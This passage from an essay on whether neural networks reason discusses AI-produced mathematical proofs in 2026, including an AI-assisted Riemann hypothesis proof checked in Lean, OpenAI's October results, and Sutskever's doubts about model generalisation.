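Mathematicians will need months to work out whether the October proofs contain important new ideas or mostly combine existing ones. The paper on the zeta function proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Leech and colleagues quote a verdict of "nothing much" on its originality.

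The mathematician Roman Sauer is more impressed. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he repeats the common wisdom that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they use repeatedly. One of his own is to replace a curved space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model used this trick to solve two problems that have almost nothing in common, and Sauer calls both solutions "deeply creative".

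Combining known techniques is no reason to deny that the model reasons. On Boghossian's and Broome's accounts, inference depends on how a thinker gets from premises to a conclusion, so the premises need not be new. Finding that a technique from one field works in a distant one is also good evidence of reasoning by the new-cases standard. A machine like Block's, which only looks up answers its makers have stored, would have no answer to an open problem because nobody could have stored one.

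Proofs are in one way stronger evidence of machine reasoning than Go moves. A Go move doesn't show how the player chose it, and a network may have chosen it by recognising a pattern. A proof sets out its inferences, and readers or a proof checker can test each one. The model could still have found the proof in a different way from the one it printed, but it can't have produced a long valid proof without getting the dependencies between the steps right.

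### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

Anthropic had already asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis earlier in 2026. Claude did not prove it, but the attempt produced a new partial result about the zeta function. Claude wrote up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then examined the work, and another employee worked with Claude on a version in Lean.

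The successful proof came from a closer collaboration. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account. Alpöge chose the direction, starting with an easier version of the problem and moving towards one in which two ideas might combine. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Alpöge's description sounds more like a new connection.

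A person therefore made at least some of the choices between directions, which the selection rule makes in AlphaGo's tree search. So the most famous AI proof is weaker evidence for Sutskever's claim than many of the less famous ones from October. It shows that Claude could contribute an essential step to one of the hardest proofs in mathematics, but not that Claude could have found the proof alone. Its earlier attempt suggests that it could not have done so at that time. The models may have improved between the two attempts, so we can't credit the whole difference to Alpöge.

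Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. Someone who read one line every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need more than five years to finish it. Confidence in the proof therefore rests on programs. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked it within a day:

1. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts had examined carefully.
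2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same proof file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement and not some easier one.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound. The volunteers also ran the checks on a plain export of the proof, so any malicious code hidden in the original couldn't interfere.

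The theorem is therefore certain, but mathematicians don't yet understand the proof. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The theorem is as strong as evidence gets by the results standard, but we have little more than Alpöge's own account to assess it by the process standard.

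Alessandro Maria Masullo's 900-page draft proof, written without AI, may offer a comparison. Williams reports that Masullo had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier and that they are still working through it. If it is correct, a person proved the same theorem in less than 1/250 of the pages. Formal proofs spell out steps that people skip, but they don't usually need that much more space, so the AI-assisted proof may contain many detours.

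### Are the models mainly good at finding counterexamples?

A sceptic could suspect that AI systems do well in mathematics by guessing and checking. A single counterexample can refute a general claim, so a program that quickly generates and tests candidates might settle many open problems with little insight. Proving a general claim takes more than successful examples, however many the program finds.

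OpenAI's October release doesn't support this suspicion. Leech and colleagues class most of the results as general proofs and only 78 of the 372, or 21%, as counterexamples. The result about the zeta function is general because it rules out zeros throughout an infinitely long region, which no amount of checking individual points could do.

Another October paper concerns whether any algorithm can tell, for every equation built from integers, unknowns, addition and multiplication, whether it has a solution in fractions. Testing equations one by one could not settle this, because the question covers all of them. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do the same for solutions in integers. They had not settled the case of fractions because nobody could find a suitable formula that picks out the integers among the fractions. The model's 62-page proof avoids that step, but it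 depends on two other new results from the same release that nobody had confirmed by 10 October.

### What the proofs establish about one network

The systems differ in how much help the network had from outside:

| System | Search or guidance from outside | Written steps | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's network playing alone | None | No | No |
| AlphaProof (2024) | Tree search with a proof checker | Formal steps | Yes |
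| DeepMind's Olympiad model (2025) | None over formal steps | Prose | Yes, in parallel |
| Chaudhuri's basic agent (2026) | A loop with a proof checker | Formal steps | Yes |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution (2026) | A swarm of 10,000 agents | Yes | Yes |
| Most of OpenAI's October results (2026) | None reported | Yes | One prompt, perhaps several lines |
| The Riemann hypothesis (2026) | A mathematician | Yes | Yes |

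The evidence is strongest that neural networks can reason without an outside search program. The 2025 Olympiad models needed no tree search, and most of the October results apparently needed no coordinating program either. These results make it hard to argue that a neural network can contribute only quick judgements while hand-written search does the reasoning, as one could still argue about AlphaGo.

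All of these systems used written steps, so their proofs are no evidence that a single forward pass can do this kind of reasoning. The theorems about fixed-depth networks don't rule out a one-pass proof of any particular statement, but models that have to answer immediately already struggle with questions that take three or four look-ups. Sutskever's Go example was about a single forward pass, but the results in mathematics confirm his conclusion only for networks that build on their own earlier output for a very long time.

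Repeated attempts are harder to separate out, because a model that writes millions of tokens can give up and start again many times in what looks from outside like one attempt. A developer who samples a hundred short solutions may examine the same possibilities as a model that works through a hundred ideas in one text. The second case is more interesting for Fridman's question, since the network itself has to determine when an idea has failed.

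Mathematics is also only partly an open-ended domain, because everyone can agree on whether a finished proof is valid. A sceptic can accept everything so far and still doubt that the same networks reason well where people can't agree on whether an answer is right.

### Sutskever's doubts in 2025

By 2025 Sutskever had become one of these sceptics. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this a very fundamental problem. He was puzzled that models could do so well on hard tests and have so little economic effect. In his example, a user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model introduces a second one. When the user points this out, the model apologises and brings back the first bug, and the two bugs can alternate indefinitely.

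Sutskever offered two explanations. Reinforcement learning may make models too narrowly focused. Alternatively, developers who want good scores at release may choose training tasks that resemble the public tests, and the models may then generalise too poorly to do as well on other tasks.

Sutskever described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and learns every problem and technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel both expected the second to have the better career. Sutskever said today's models are like the first student, but to an even greater degree.

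This analogy fits the mathematical results fairly well, because a student who has every proof technique at hand should be very good at noticing that a trick from one field solves a problem in another, which is what Sauer admired. But the October results cover most broad areas of mathematics, and the model solved problems that the best specialists had failed to solve. If the training was narrow, it still covered nearly all of mathematics. Williams raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

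Sutskever also thought that a network could be trained to judge half-finished reasoning. When Patel brought up DeepSeek's difficulty with this, Sutskever replied that it sounded like a "lack of faith in deep learning". He expected such value functions to make reinforcement learning more efficient, but thought that the same results were possible without them, only more slowly. That is plausible where somebody can grade the final answer. But a negotiation or an essay has no certain result for a value function to learn from, and more time wouldn't provide one.

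Poor judgement could also keep a model from considering alternatives at all. In mathematics, a bad idea often leads to a contradiction or a step that can't be proved, which makes the problem easy to notice. But a dull research question still leads to a report that looks finished, and a model that judges its first draft to be good has no reason to write a second.

The narrow training that Sutskever suspects might instead leave a model short of good ideas. To distinguish this problem from poor judgement, a model could write twenty reports on the same task, and the model and an experienced researcher could each choose the best. If the researcher found a good report that the model had passed over, the model would be able to produce good work but not to recognise it. If all twenty reports recycled the same ideas, better judgement wouldn't be enough.
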